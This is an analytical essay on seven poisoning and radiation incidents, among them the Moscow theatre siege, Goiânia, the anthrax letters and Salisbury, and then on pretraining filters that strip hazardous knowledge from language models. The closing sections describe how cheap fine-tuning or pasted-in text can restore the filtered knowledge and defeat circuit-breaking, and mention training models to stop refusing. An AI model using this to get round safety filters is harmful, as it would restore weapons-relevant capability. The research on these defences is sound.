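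The team also needed to identify the radioactive element. CNEN's deputy coordinator reasoned that the material had spread too easily to be cobalt, a metal, and was probably a caesium salt. That pointed to Prussian blue as the treatment, the same drug Litvinenko later received because his poison was misidentified. In Goiânia, doctors used it more extensively than after any previous radiation accident, and it removed caesium from the body very effectively.

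A report on a similar accident in Mexico in 1983 also helped. The deputy coordinator had read it and therefore recommended a thorough survey before any clean-up began. But the IAEA complained that accessible publications had covered other accidents so unevenly that useful information was lost. According to the International Radiation Protection Association, Brazil's request for a review of the lessons from Goiânia led to more open reporting.

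### Moscow: an antidote without an explanation

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, took more than 900 people hostage and planted explosives among them. Early on 26 October, Russian security forces used an incapacitating gas and stormed the building. They killed the hostage-takers, and the main explosives never went off. More than 700 hostages survived, but well over 100 died.

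Survivors and bereaved relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. Its judgment, *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), summarises testimony from dozens of doctors, paramedics and rescue workers. They had prepared for an explosion. Hospitals had brought in extra surgeons and operating tables, and the rescue service had parked bulldozers and cranes near the theatre. Some of the heavy vehicles later got in the way of ambulances.

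Russian investigators found that neither the head of Moscow's health department nor the director of its emergency medical centre knew about the gas in advance. The city's chief emergency physician learned about it from the news. One paramedic, alone with 22 hostages on a bus, heard about it from a newspaper reporter who had climbed aboard.

Many doctors identified the family of drugs without being told. The worst-affected hostages were in comas, with bluish skin and only eight to ten breaths a minute, and others had very small pupils, much as in an ordinary overdose. A doctor who reached the theatre at 7:02 recognised opioid poisoning when he examined the victims, as did an ambulance doctor when he saw his first patients. Experience of overdoses led doctors in Moscow to the right answer, although it had misled the paramedics in Salisbury.

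Others took longer or never reached a diagnosis. One ambulance doctor gave only oxygen. The chief emergency physician at City Hospital No. 7 said word to use naloxone came from the hospital's administration 50 to 70 minutes after the first patients arrived. *Fentanyls continue to replace heroin in the drug arena*, a review of these drugs, says hospital doctors spent several hours trying various antidotes. That may be true of some hospitals, but the testimony shows many doctors were much faster.

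### Too little naloxone, too late

Recognising opioid poisoning was of limited use to a doctor who had too little naloxone for a busload of patients. Staff gave the European Court of Human Rights quite different accounts of their supplies:

| Place | Patients | Naloxone, according to staff |
|---|---|---|
| War Veterans Hospital No. 1 | At least 89 | None in stock; an official brought a plastic bag full |
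| City Hospital No. 13 | 356 | Some, but not enough; about 100 more doses came that day |
| City Hospital No. 7 | 98 | About 40 doses; more came later that morning |
| One city bus | 40 | 10 ampoules |
| Another city bus | 17, four apparently dead | 6 doses |

The Russian government maintained that supplies were adequate and that special forces officers had injected most of the hostages with the antidote inside the theatre. If so, the planners had expected opioid poisoning and equipped the officers with the antidote, but left the hospitals to work out what was wrong.

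The Court doubted that so many hostages had received naloxone. Video of the main entrance showed only one injection, and the records of about 60 of the dead contained no sign of medical help. Nobody marked the people who had received naloxone, so some may have had it twice and others not at all. An ambulance dispatcher received an order at 8:15 to put more naloxone in the vehicles. The director of the emergency medical centre said the evacuation ended at that time.

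More naloxone would not have saved everyone. The chief emergency physician said it produced no tangible results, while most other doctors considered it the main treatment. The health department said it did little for people who had already gone without oxygen for a long time, which fits both views. Naloxone can restore breathing but cannot reverse brain damage. In the meantime, patients needed somebody to keep their airways open and breathe for them, and many travelled on buses with one medic or none.

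### Whether the name of the drug mattered

Several senior doctors testified that the name of the gas was irrelevant. Two toxicologists said its exact formula would not have helped them. But many of the doctors and paramedics at the theatre said the lack of information had harmed the rescue.

The Moscow doctors and toxicologists were partly talking about different things. One ambulance doctor said that crews should have known the gas, or at least the group of drugs it belonged to. Another thought the exact name unimportant but wanted to know what was in it. A doctor at the War Veterans Hospital said that the treatment would probably have been the same, but that with a warning the hospital, which had four ventilators, would have tried to get more. The toxicologists were probably right that hospitals didn't need the formula, but knowing the family of drugs would have let them work out what to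 collect before the patients arrived.

The Court added that rescue workers could not be expected to diagnose people as doctors could. The rescuers laid most of the unconscious hostages on their backs, which made the hostages more likely to choke on vomit or their own tongues. Turning an unconscious person onto their side is ordinary first aid and doesn't require identifying the drug. But the crews were equipped to dig people out of rubble, and nobody had warned them that they would have to keep hundreds of unconscious people breathing. Even the report by Russia's Centre for Disaster Medicine, which praised the rescue, listed the lack of information about the chemical among the factors that made medical help less effective.

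The mass evacuation began at about seven o'clock. The Court calculated that the authorities had at least 90 minutes to brief the medics and send for medicine after they used the gas, but they did neither. Most of the hostages remained in the gas-filled hall for more than an hour, and the Court found no explanation for this.

Secrecy before the assault was easier to defend. On 25 October the security service had arrested a man for telephoning the hostage-takers to tell them what was happening outside, and a court later convicted him. The European judges accepted that the service might have feared a leak, and did not criticise it for not telling medics about the plan well in advance. But they could not see why it had said nothing immediately before or after releasing the gas. Hughes later took a similar view of the restricted police guidance in England, which he thought was understandable only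 until the government named the poison.

In the Moscow case, knowledge of the agent was withheld from doctors. They could infer the most useful part of it from their patients' symptoms, but by then it was too late to prepare.

### The death toll and the judgment

Counts of the dead differ slightly. At the end of 2002, investigators counted 129 dead hostages, three of whom had been shot. In October 2003, prosecutors attributed five deaths to the hostage-takers and 125 to the aftermath of the assault, a total of 130. The review *Fentanyl and its derivatives* and The Moscow Times (2011) also give 130. *Fentanyls continue to replace heroin in the drug arena* gives 127, and *Wartime toxicology*, a paper on chemical and radiological threats in Ukraine, gives about 131. The Court attributed the differences mainly to varying counting methods and gaps in hospital and morgue records.

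Russian forensic doctors attributed the deaths to a combination of stress, thirst, immobility, chronic illness and the gas, and called the effect of the gas indirect at most. Martin Furmanski, an American toxicologist whom a bereaved relative consulted, pointed out that nobody had died of medical causes in three days of captivity, but scores died soon after the gas was used. His argument is persuasive, and the Court also regarded the gas as the primary cause.

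The number of people a better rescue would have saved is much less certain. In the files that gave an exact time of death, the largest group had died between 8:00 and 8:30. The Court inferred that a fairly large number of hostages were still alive when they left the hall. But a doctor at City Hospital No. 13 said staff there had estimated times of death that evening, based on when patients arrived, so some of those people may have died earlier. The health department reported that 114 people were already dead when they reached hospital, but its head had helped organise the rescue and had an interest in that conclusion.

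The Court ruled that storming the theatre and using the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, because there was a real risk of mass killing and the gas left them a high chance of survival. But it found that Russia had violated that right by planning and carrying out the rescue badly, citing poor exchange of information, the late evacuation, weak coordination, and a lack of treatment and equipment at the scene. It also found the official investigation inadequate. According to The Moscow Times, the judges awarded about 1.25 million euros in total.

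### When outsiders identified the drugs

Four days after the assault, Russia's health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, confirmed under pressure that the gas contained derivatives of fentanyl, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. He did not say which ones. Officials could have told the hospitals the drug family on the first morning without revealing the exact composition.

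By May 2003, American toxicologists were discussing fentanyl derivatives in *Unexpected "gas" casualties in Moscow*, an analysis of the evidence then available. The security service never gave Russia's own investigators the exact formula, although some of them were security service officers.

Doctors at the theatre recognised the effects of an opioid within minutes of seeing their first patients, but laboratory confirmation from outside Russia took ten years. *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012) reports that British government scientists tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third, and found two drugs of the fentanyl family.

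## What was missing and how fast it arrived, compared across the cases

The length of a delay in identifying an agent is a poor guide to the harm the delay caused. Doctors at the Moscow theatre recognised the type of poison within minutes of seeing their first patients, yet more people died there than in the other six incidents combined. Litvinenko's doctors waited about three weeks to learn what had poisoned him, and knowing sooner would not have saved him.

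Times in the table run from when a doctor or ambulance crew first saw a patient. The first correct suspicion is when somebody first named the right agent or its family. "Est." marks times based on incomplete or conflicting accounts, and the whole last column is judgement. The anthrax letters have two rows because doctors in Florida and officials in Washington lacked different things.

| Case | First belief | First correct suspicion | Confirmation | Where the answer came from | Kind of gap | Would an earlier answer have helped? |
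|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | Explosion and fire, then tear gas | 1.5 to 2.5 hours (est.) | About 2.5 hours | A doctor's experience with pesticides; television; a call from Matsumoto | Undelivered | Perhaps a few severe patients, and many hospital staff |
| Anthrax, Florida, 2001 | Meningitis | Same day | 2 days | An infectious disease doctor; a state laboratory | Small for this patient | Probably not |
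| Anthrax, Washington, 2001 | A virus; postal workers not at risk | 1 day | 3 days | Hospital doctors in Virginia; blood cultures | Unknown and undelivered | Possibly the two men who died |
| Litvinenko, 2006 | Stomach infection | 13 days | 21 days | A haematologist; toxicologists; police; a nuclear weapons laboratory | Undelivered | Not him; less contamination of others |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Opioid overdose | About 5 hours (est.) | 36 hours for the family | A police CBRN officer; an internet search; Porton Down | Mostly undelivered | Probably little |
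| Amesbury, 2018 | Overdose or cardiac arrest | 8.5 hours; minutes for the second patient | 1 to 4 days (est.) | Paramedics who remembered Salisbury; a bedside test | Undelivered | No, for either patient |
| Goiânia, 1987 | Food poisoning or allergy | 13 days | 14 days | A patient's own suspicion; two doctors; a visiting physicist | Undelivered | Yes, up to four lives |
| Moscow, 2002 | Blast injuries expected | Minutes | 4 days, from a minister; 10 years, from a foreign laboratory | Doctors' experience of overdoses | Withheld | Yes, but nobody knows how many |

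Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting point chosen. The Florida doctors look very quick if we count from Robert Stevens, but the first patient with skin anthrax had seen a doctor six days before Stevens did.

The case that earlier information would have helped is strongest for Goiânia and Moscow, followed by the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington. Responders in all three places could have acted without knowing the exact agent. The doctors in Goiânia needed to consider radiation, the Moscow hospitals needed to be told before the buses arrived that they would be treating opioid poisoning, and the managers at Brentwood needed to know that a sealed letter could leak.

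### When the family of agent was enough

Doctors in Tokyo, Salisbury and Moscow chose their main drugs based on what they saw in their patients. *Wartime toxicology* recommends this approach and advises starting treatment as early as possible, ideally before the patient reaches hospital.

Knowing only the family of agent helps less with radiation, because "radiation" is too broad a category to guide treatment. Andres Virchis suspected radiation in Litvinenko's case, but his suspicion led only to the misleading Geiger counter check. In Goiânia, the specialists had to work out that the metal was probably caesium before they could choose Prussian blue.

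Anthrax falls somewhere in between. According to *Clinical Issues in the Prophylaxis, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Anthrax* (2002), six of the 11 patients with inhalation anthrax survived with intensive care and combinations of antibiotics. A doctor who suspected any serious bacterial infection might have started much the same treatment. The two Brentwood men who died went home without antibiotics because nobody suspected such an infection. The paper describes inhalation anthrax as hard to tell from a flu-like illness, with changes on the first chest X-ray that were sometimes subtle. One useful clue it gives is that few of the anthrax patients had a runny nose.

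### Who recognised the poison

The answer often came from someone with unusual experience. Ishimatsu had treated pesticide poisoning, Virchis knew what radiotherapy does to bone marrow, and one of the Amesbury paramedics had been at the bench in Salisbury. But the Moscow doctors needed only their ordinary experience of drug overdoses. In Goiânia, a junkyard manager's wife with no relevant training connected the illnesses with the glowing powder.

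Expertise could also mislead. John Henry knew a great deal about rare poisons, but he supported the mistaken diagnosis of thallium poisoning. The US officials interviewed by ASPR TRACIE said that an intensive care doctor in Salisbury considered a nerve-agent-type poison on the first night, but that the Skripals' clear lungs led him away from it. Clear lungs didn't fit what he knew about patients with that kind of poisoning.

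The same interview describes several clues from the first night and day. The nurses changed sheets soaked with sweat, although neither patient had a fever. One patient's heart slowed to 12 beats a minute and responded to atropine. Both had high blood levels of lactic acid, which a seizure can cause, but the levels did not fall as quickly as they should have after a seizure.

This account is second-hand and conflicts with the public inquiry on one point. The officials said that neither patient had difficulty breathing, but Hughes found that Yulia Skripal was struggling to breathe at all. His version is more reliable for the first hour because he heard from the people who treated her at the scene. The officials may have been describing the patients after the crews had helped them to breathe.

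Ishimatsu's case also lacked a sign, the petrol-like smell, but that did not stop him because he was treating symptoms and had not yet settled on a diagnosis.

### What the laboratories added

In several cases a routine test was enough to change what people did, although only a specialist laboratory could identify the polonium or the exact Novichok. Dewan and colleagues report that blood from all four Brentwood patients grew anthrax bacteria within 24 hours. Hospitals culture blood whenever they suspect a serious infection, so nobody had to think of anthrax first. Official confirmation took longer, and for the two men who died it came two and four days after their deaths.

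The decisive instrument in Goiânia was a detector for finding uranium ore, and in Amesbury it was a bedside device that the hospital had received in March. The bedside device could reveal a nerve agent only if a doctor decided to use it, while a blood culture or a radiation detector can detect something nobody suspected.

Litvinenko's case is the only one in which the doctors needed a specialist laboratory to identify the agent. Laboratory work mattered least in the Moscow case, where the result came far too late to help any patient.

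### Why knowledge of exposure came later

Investigators usually learned what was wrong with the patients before they learned where the danger was. In Salisbury, they identified the family of the poison in 36 hours but took 12 days to trace it to the door handle. In Washington, laboratories could easily identify anthrax while officials still thought sealed letters were safe.

One reason is that a doctor can keep examining the same patient, while an investigator must search everywhere the patient has been. Even in Florida, where the diagnosis was fast, investigators found the source only after the laboratory confirmed anthrax. Traeger and colleagues took samples on 5 October, the day after confirmation, and found anthrax on Stevens's keyboard and in his mailbox at work. His co-workers then remembered that on 19 September he had held stationery with white powder on it close to his face. Investigators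 never recovered the letter.

Another reason is that medical textbooks describe diseases, but nobody had studied what happens when anthrax goes through a sorting machine. Dull, Wilson and colleagues (2002) did so after Brentwood had closed, in *Bacillus anthracis Aerosolization Associated with a Contaminated Mail Sorting Machine*. They grew one colony of anthrax from air sampled around the contaminated machine before they switched it on, and six from air sampled while it sorted clean dummy mail. They could not say how much risk this had meant for the staff. The team included CDC scientists and Bill Kournikakis, the Canadian scientist whose report on anthrax letters had gone unread at the CDC the previous October.

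In Goiânia the order was reversed, and the manager's wife identified the source of the illness before any doctor had correctly diagnosed it. She had an advantage over the investigators in Salisbury because the caesium glowed and she had seen people handle it.

### Why responders guess the common cause first

Hughes thought ambulance crews and police officers were "only too likely" to have dealt with opioid overdoses, and very unlikely to have met a pesticide poisoning, let alone a nerve agent. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters.

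Suppose a crew finds someone unconscious and barely breathing, and that, ignoring other causes, opioid overdoses outnumber nerve agent poisonings among such patients by 10,000 to 1. Each new sign changes these odds according to how much more common it is with one cause than with the other. If 80% of nerve agent patients have heavy secretions but only 2% of overdose patients do, finding heavy secretions reduces the odds in favour of an overdose by a factor of 40, to 250 to 1.

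| What the crew learns | How common with a nerve agent | How common with an overdose | Odds, overdose to nerve agent | Chance of a nerve agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, barely breathing | Starting point | Starting point | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| Pinpoint pupils | 90% | 90% | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| Heavy secretions | 80% | 2% | 250 to 1 | 0.4% |
| A second patient collapses too | 50% | 2% | 10 to 1 | 9% |

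Pinpoint pupils do not help tell the two poisons apart, because both cause them. They were much more useful in Matsumoto, where responders used them to pick out people who needed further checks, according to *Wartime toxicology*. Responders there mostly had to tell poisoned people from unharmed ones, not from people who had taken heroin.

By the last row, the chance of a nerve agent has risen almost a thousandfold, but an overdose is still ten times as likely. A crew that assumes an overdose will usually be right, but a 1 in 11 chance of a nerve agent is too high to ignore when a mistake could poison the crew. They should protect themselves and ask for help while they continue treating for an overdose.

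The Skripals did not have heavy secretions at first. With the same invented numbers, 20% of nerve agent patients and 98% of overdose patients lack them, so their absence raises the odds of an overdose to about 49,000 to 1. The second patient lowers the odds to about 2,000 to 1, which still strongly favors an overdose, so the doctor who dropped the idea of a nerve agent on the first night was reasoning sensibly. But the 20% figure is based on textbook descriptions of nerve agents, and a Novichok absorbed through the skin may cause heavy secretions much later or not at all.

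The internet search provided stronger evidence than any of the physical signs. Suppose that half of all nerve agent victims are people whom a foreign state has an obvious reason to kill, and that only one overdose patient in a million is. Learning that the patient is a former spy then multiplies the odds of a nerve agent by 500,000, raising them to about 250 to 1 in favour. That figure is too high, because the calculation leaves out every other poison an assassin might use. Still, it shows why both the police and the doctors reconsidered the case after searching for the patient's name online.

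The starting odds matter just as much. After March 2018, a crew near Salisbury might reasonably have started at 100 to 1 in favour of an overdose instead of 10,000 to 1. Heavy secretions and a second patient would then make a nerve agent ten times as likely as an overdose, which is roughly how the Amesbury paramedics saw it. But the police also knew that Charlie Rowley used drugs. If that is true of 90% of overdose patients but only 1% of people who might come across a discarded poison, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of an overdose. On these numbers, the officers had good reason to think an overdose more likely, but they were wrong to treat the question as settled when there was still a one in ten chance that the paramedics were right.

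One weakness of the method is that it treats each piece of evidence as independent. Two friends who share a bad batch of drugs may well collapse together, so a second patient is weaker evidence in a flat where people inject drugs than on a park bench.

Doctors faced similar odds with anthrax. Even after Stevens's diagnosis, nearly every suspicion turned out to be wrong. Traeger and colleagues report that officials reviewed more than 500 intensive care charts in Palm Beach County, while state laboratories tested 293 samples of bacteria to rule out anthrax and found none. The health department also received 226 reports of illness among the county's 3,263 postal workers in about two weeks, and none was anthrax. It is reasonable to ask doctors for a cheap test or a telephone call when a rare cause would be disastrous to miss, but not to ask them to assume that cause.

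### Berlin, 2020, and what each incident left for the next

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny became confused, sweated heavily and collapsed on a flight within Russia. The plane made an emergency landing, and he reached a hospital in Omsk about two hours after he fell ill. Two days later a German air ambulance took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. His doctors there described his treatment in *Novichok nerve agent poisoning* (Steindl, Boehmerle and colleagues, 2021), published in *The Lancet*.

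He arrived in Berlin in a deep coma about 55 hours after the first symptoms, with a slow heart rate, small pupils, a low temperature, heavy sweating and excess saliva. A blood test found very low levels of butyrylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerve agents block along with acetylcholinesterase. Many hospitals can run this test because doctors normally use it to check the liver. From the signs and the test, the team diagnosed severe poisoning with a substance that blocks cholinesterase. They gave him atropine and obidoxime, an oxime similar to pralidoxime, and the signs of overstimulation went away within an hour.

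A specialist laboratory then found that Navalny's acetylcholinesterase was completely blocked and that obidoxime was not freeing it, so the doctors stopped the drug after a day. They continued atropine for ten days. The German government announced two weeks after the diagnosis that the poison was a Novichok. According to the doctors, learning the exact agent "did not affect therapeutic decisions". Navalny came off the ventilator completely on day 24, left hospital on day 33 and had almost fully recovered by day 55.

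The doctors in Omsk probably did the most to save him. Steindl and colleagues think he survived mainly because he was on a ventilator within two or three hours and had not been badly short of oxygen before that. The discharge report from Omsk, as they summarise it, lists breathing failure and metabolic disorders and does not mention a nerve agent. The Berlin laboratory found atropine in his blood, which suggests that the Omsk doctors had given him some, but nobody in Berlin knew when or how much. As in Salisbury, general intensive care kept the patient alive while the diagnosis was missing or unstated.

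Britain had recently had five other Novichok patients, but Steindl and colleagues wrote that no clinical details of those cases had been published. The next doctors to treat a Novichok patient, more than two years after the Skripals collapsed, therefore had no case report to consult. They relied mainly on medical knowledge of pesticide poisoning, which they say kills more than 100,000 people a year in southeast Asia.

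Some of the experience from Salisbury had spread in other ways. The Berlin doctors cite a 2019 article on managing nerve agent poisoning for their choice of sedative. J. D. Haslam, who co-wrote it, appears to be the Salisbury consultant. The White House set up a working group after the British poisonings. According to ASPR TRACIE, the group produced four guides on this generation of nerve agents for first responders and hospitals, covering problems such as delayed symptoms.

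In other incidents too, the formal paper arrived late and informal channels mattered more. The Matsumoto doctors' article came out after the Tokyo attack, so responders had to rely on the telephone call instead. *Clinical Issues in the Prophylaxis, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Anthrax* described the disease for doctors, based on the 2001 patients, but only after the outbreak was over. Goiânia was an exception because the report on the Mexican accident was available in time for the clean-up.

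The individual case reports also don't show what would happen if a patient received an oxime in the first hour. The Salisbury doctors thought pralidoxime had helped, although ASPR TRACIE puts the first dose somewhere between 24 and 40 hours. In Berlin, a similar drug had no measurable effect on the blocked enzyme after 55 hours. The Berlin result is better evidence because it comes from a laboratory test rather than a bedside impression, but it concerns a different oxime given even later.

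### How far seven famous cases can be trusted

Seven incidents is a small sample, and they are not all independent. The Salisbury and Amesbury poisonings involved the same substance, almost certainly from the same batch, and the same hospital. The paramedics' success in June came four months after a well-known attack nearby, so it shows what people can do in unusually favourable circumstances.

In all seven cases, somebody also eventually found the answer. If Litvinenko had died a few days earlier, his doctors might never have learned why, and there would be no inquiry report. Poisonings that nobody recognised are missing from the record, and they are the ones where a lack of knowledge did most to hide the cause. Routine successes are missing too, because a hospital that calls a poisons service, gets the right answer and sends the patient home does not attract a public inquiry. Leaving out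 the unrecognised poisonings makes the existing sources of help look better than they are, while leaving out the successes makes them look worse. There is no good way to tell from these cases which effect is larger.

The times to first correct suspicion are unreliable because they come from searching the notes in hindsight for the guess that later proved right. A long list of guesses is likely to include the right answer. The police officer in Salisbury who thought of an organophosphate also considered radiation, and he would now get credit for that guess if the poison had been polonium. The times in the table are therefore best read as the earliest moment when someone might have acted. In Litvinenko's case, the result came eight days after the suspicion.

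Hindsight can also shape witnesses' accounts. Stephen Jukes, the doctor in charge of Dawn Sturgess, described to the Inquiry at least three possible diagnoses besides opioid and organophosphate poisoning. Hughes pointed out that nobody had discussed them in that detail when a detective came to the hospital to ask how Jukes was treating her. Hughes tried to allow for hindsight throughout by asking whether each decision was reasonable at the time, which is why he did not blame officials for giving no warning about discarded objects. That test is a fair way to judge people but is less useful for deciding what to change, because a decision can be reasonable even when the person making it lacked knowledge that somebody could have provided.

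Luck played a part in nearly every case. A hospital director in Matsumoto happened to see the Tokyo victims on television, a detective in the London case saw a toxicologist interviewed, and a medical physicist was visiting Goiânia. Responders can't rely on such coincidences. In Tokyo and London, the answer was already on its way by another route. In Goiânia, someone would probably have brought in a physicist before long, but by then the fire brigade would have thrown the caesium into the river.

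## How hazard filtering works and where it draws the line

In most of the seven incidents, somebody had already written down what the responders needed to know. Whether a filtered AI model would lack the same knowledge depends on which documents its developers removed before training, and developers have published little about that. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It describes building a filter for text related to biological threats and training language models with and without it.

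Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company can screen requests and answers when it runs a model on its own servers, but not when people run the model on their own machines. Knowledge that the model never learned is harder for them to extract.

### Keywords, a classifier and a new model

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers that specialists had selected as bordering on biological weapons work. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and discard the terms with no bearing on biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

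A simple text search then looks for these terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The team could either delete all the others or pass them to a classifier, a small language model that scores how closely a document resembles the hazardous papers. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, including ordinary biology papers. The team set the removal threshold at roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a faint resemblance was enough to remove a document. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the whole document is removed if any piece scores above the threshold.

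Finally, the team trained new models from scratch on the remaining text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

One version, which used the keyword search alone, removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that contained more scientific papers. Another version added the classifier in the final stage, which kept nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught there and reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

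| Model | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, no options shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% in every column. The hazard questions come from WMDP, a public test of knowledge closely related to weapons work. The multiple-choice column excludes 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The general test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects.

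The filtered models did no better than guessing when they were not shown the answer options. On multiple-choice questions, they still beat guessing by at least half as much as the unfiltered models did, perhaps because models also learn tricks for spotting the right option. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But MMLU averages a few medical subjects with law, history and dozens of others, so a loss confined to clinical knowledge could go unnoticed.

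### Putting the knowledge back

People can try to restore missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose hazardous knowledge had been suppressed only after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid that suppression, but it did not change the filtered models' hazard scores.

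However, running 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing, assuming somebody already has suitable papers to train on. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the papers to be the harder part, since producing the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000.

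Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as before on other proteins but worse on viral ones, and this loss grew with model size. In the largest model, a single virus family accounted for roughly three-quarters of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 at most.

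A protein model cannot advise a doctor, so these results apply only indirectly to emergency care. They suggest that filtering delays but does not stop a determined person who has the right data. The low price of retraining also helps defenders. A poisons service that wanted a filtered open-weight model to cover nerve agents would already have the documents, and could probably afford to retrain the model on them.

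O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another AI model. Filtered models answered these questions well when given the relevant abstract, so a model that has learned little about an agent can still use a page about it.

This result is encouraging for responders, but the test was easy. Every question came with exactly the abstract that contained its answer, and the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test shows that a filtered model can answer from the right text when given it, but not that the model could work out which text it needs. Litvinenko's doctors faced that second problem, because they had a poisons database but no reason to look up polonium.

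O'Brien has warned on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because attackers can also supply the missing text or fine-tune the model. Circuit-breaking, which is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, is a partial defence. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it made models fail even when they were given the answer, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence the team tried. If circuit-breaking also covered treatment documents, it would be worse for a hospital than filtering, because a doctor could no longer fill the gap by pasting in a guideline.

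O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep models on their own servers give trusted users a database of dual-use knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. Emergency departments and poisons services would be obvious candidates for access.

### What the laboratories have said about their own filters

Anthropic has tested a filter that covers chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards as well as biological ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to score documents. The researchers chose a small language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text, then trained pairs of models with and without the documents it flagged. At their preferred threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

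The team describes this as a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its lead over the 25% that guessing would score. That is fair, but the unfiltered model had little hazard knowledge to lose. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. When the team filtered more aggressively, scores for ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. The team did not publish the share of documents removed, and it left tests of fine-tuning and supplied text for later work.

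The team had no labelled documents for testing its classifiers, so it asked an AI model to write some. The harmless ones were answers to chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions. A guide to treating nerve agent patients doesn't closely resemble either kind, so the test may not show how the classifiers would handle one. Adding the best-scoring classifier as a second check left the trained model with slightly more hazard knowledge than a model trained without any filter, possibly because real documents differ from artificial ones. The team did read samples of the text that its filters flagged, and judged that it was the harmful material it wanted to remove.

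OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in the same month. In the model card, OpenAI said it had reused the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and had focused on "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The paper compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After extra training to stop both models refusing, their biology scores were about the same.

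Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. But their comparison mainly tests halving the datasets, since they do not say whether o4-mini had gone through the same CBRN filters. Halving is also a weak intervention, because a fact that appears in many papers will still appear in half of them.

The three teams' results ranged from near-complete ignorance on one test to no visible change, probably because the teams removed different amounts of training data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

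Companies have become only slightly more open since then. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic were "incredibly secretive" about how they prepare their training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to "rigorous filtering" that maintains quality and reduces potential risks. In June 2026 Anthropic described how it prepared data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in similarly general terms. The two models have the same weights, so Anthropic relies on Fable 5's additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, not on missing knowledge, to make it safer than Mythos 5.

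Meta said in April 2026 that the protections for its Muse Spark model begin with filtering its training data. But the model still has a great deal of hazard knowledge. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* reports that it scored 88.4% on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark and 85.6% on the chemistry part, close to its competitors' scores. Meta concluded that the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" level in chemistry and biology before other safeguards were applied. Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, scored slightly higher on both parts. For that model, Meta lists refusal, resistance to manipulation, deterrence and monitoring as its chemical and biological protections, and doesn't mention data filtering.

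Models can guess some WMDP answers, but guessing doesn't explain scores near 90%. One group of experts scored about 60% on a subset of the questions. If a doctor in 2026 asks a leading commercial model about nerve agents, the model is therefore more likely to refuse than to lack the knowledge. Large gaps in knowledge are more plausible in open-weight models whose developers filter training data heavily.

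### Removing medicine while keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on growing vegetables can lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. This makes their study the best measurement so far of what happens to clinical knowledge when a filter targets it.

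The search for medical tokens began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable topics. A token was labelled medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features. The label was then extended to neighbouring tokens with weaker signals, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". A much smaller classifier learned from these examples and labelled the full training data. In the most thorough version, a placeholder replaced every medical token.

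After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

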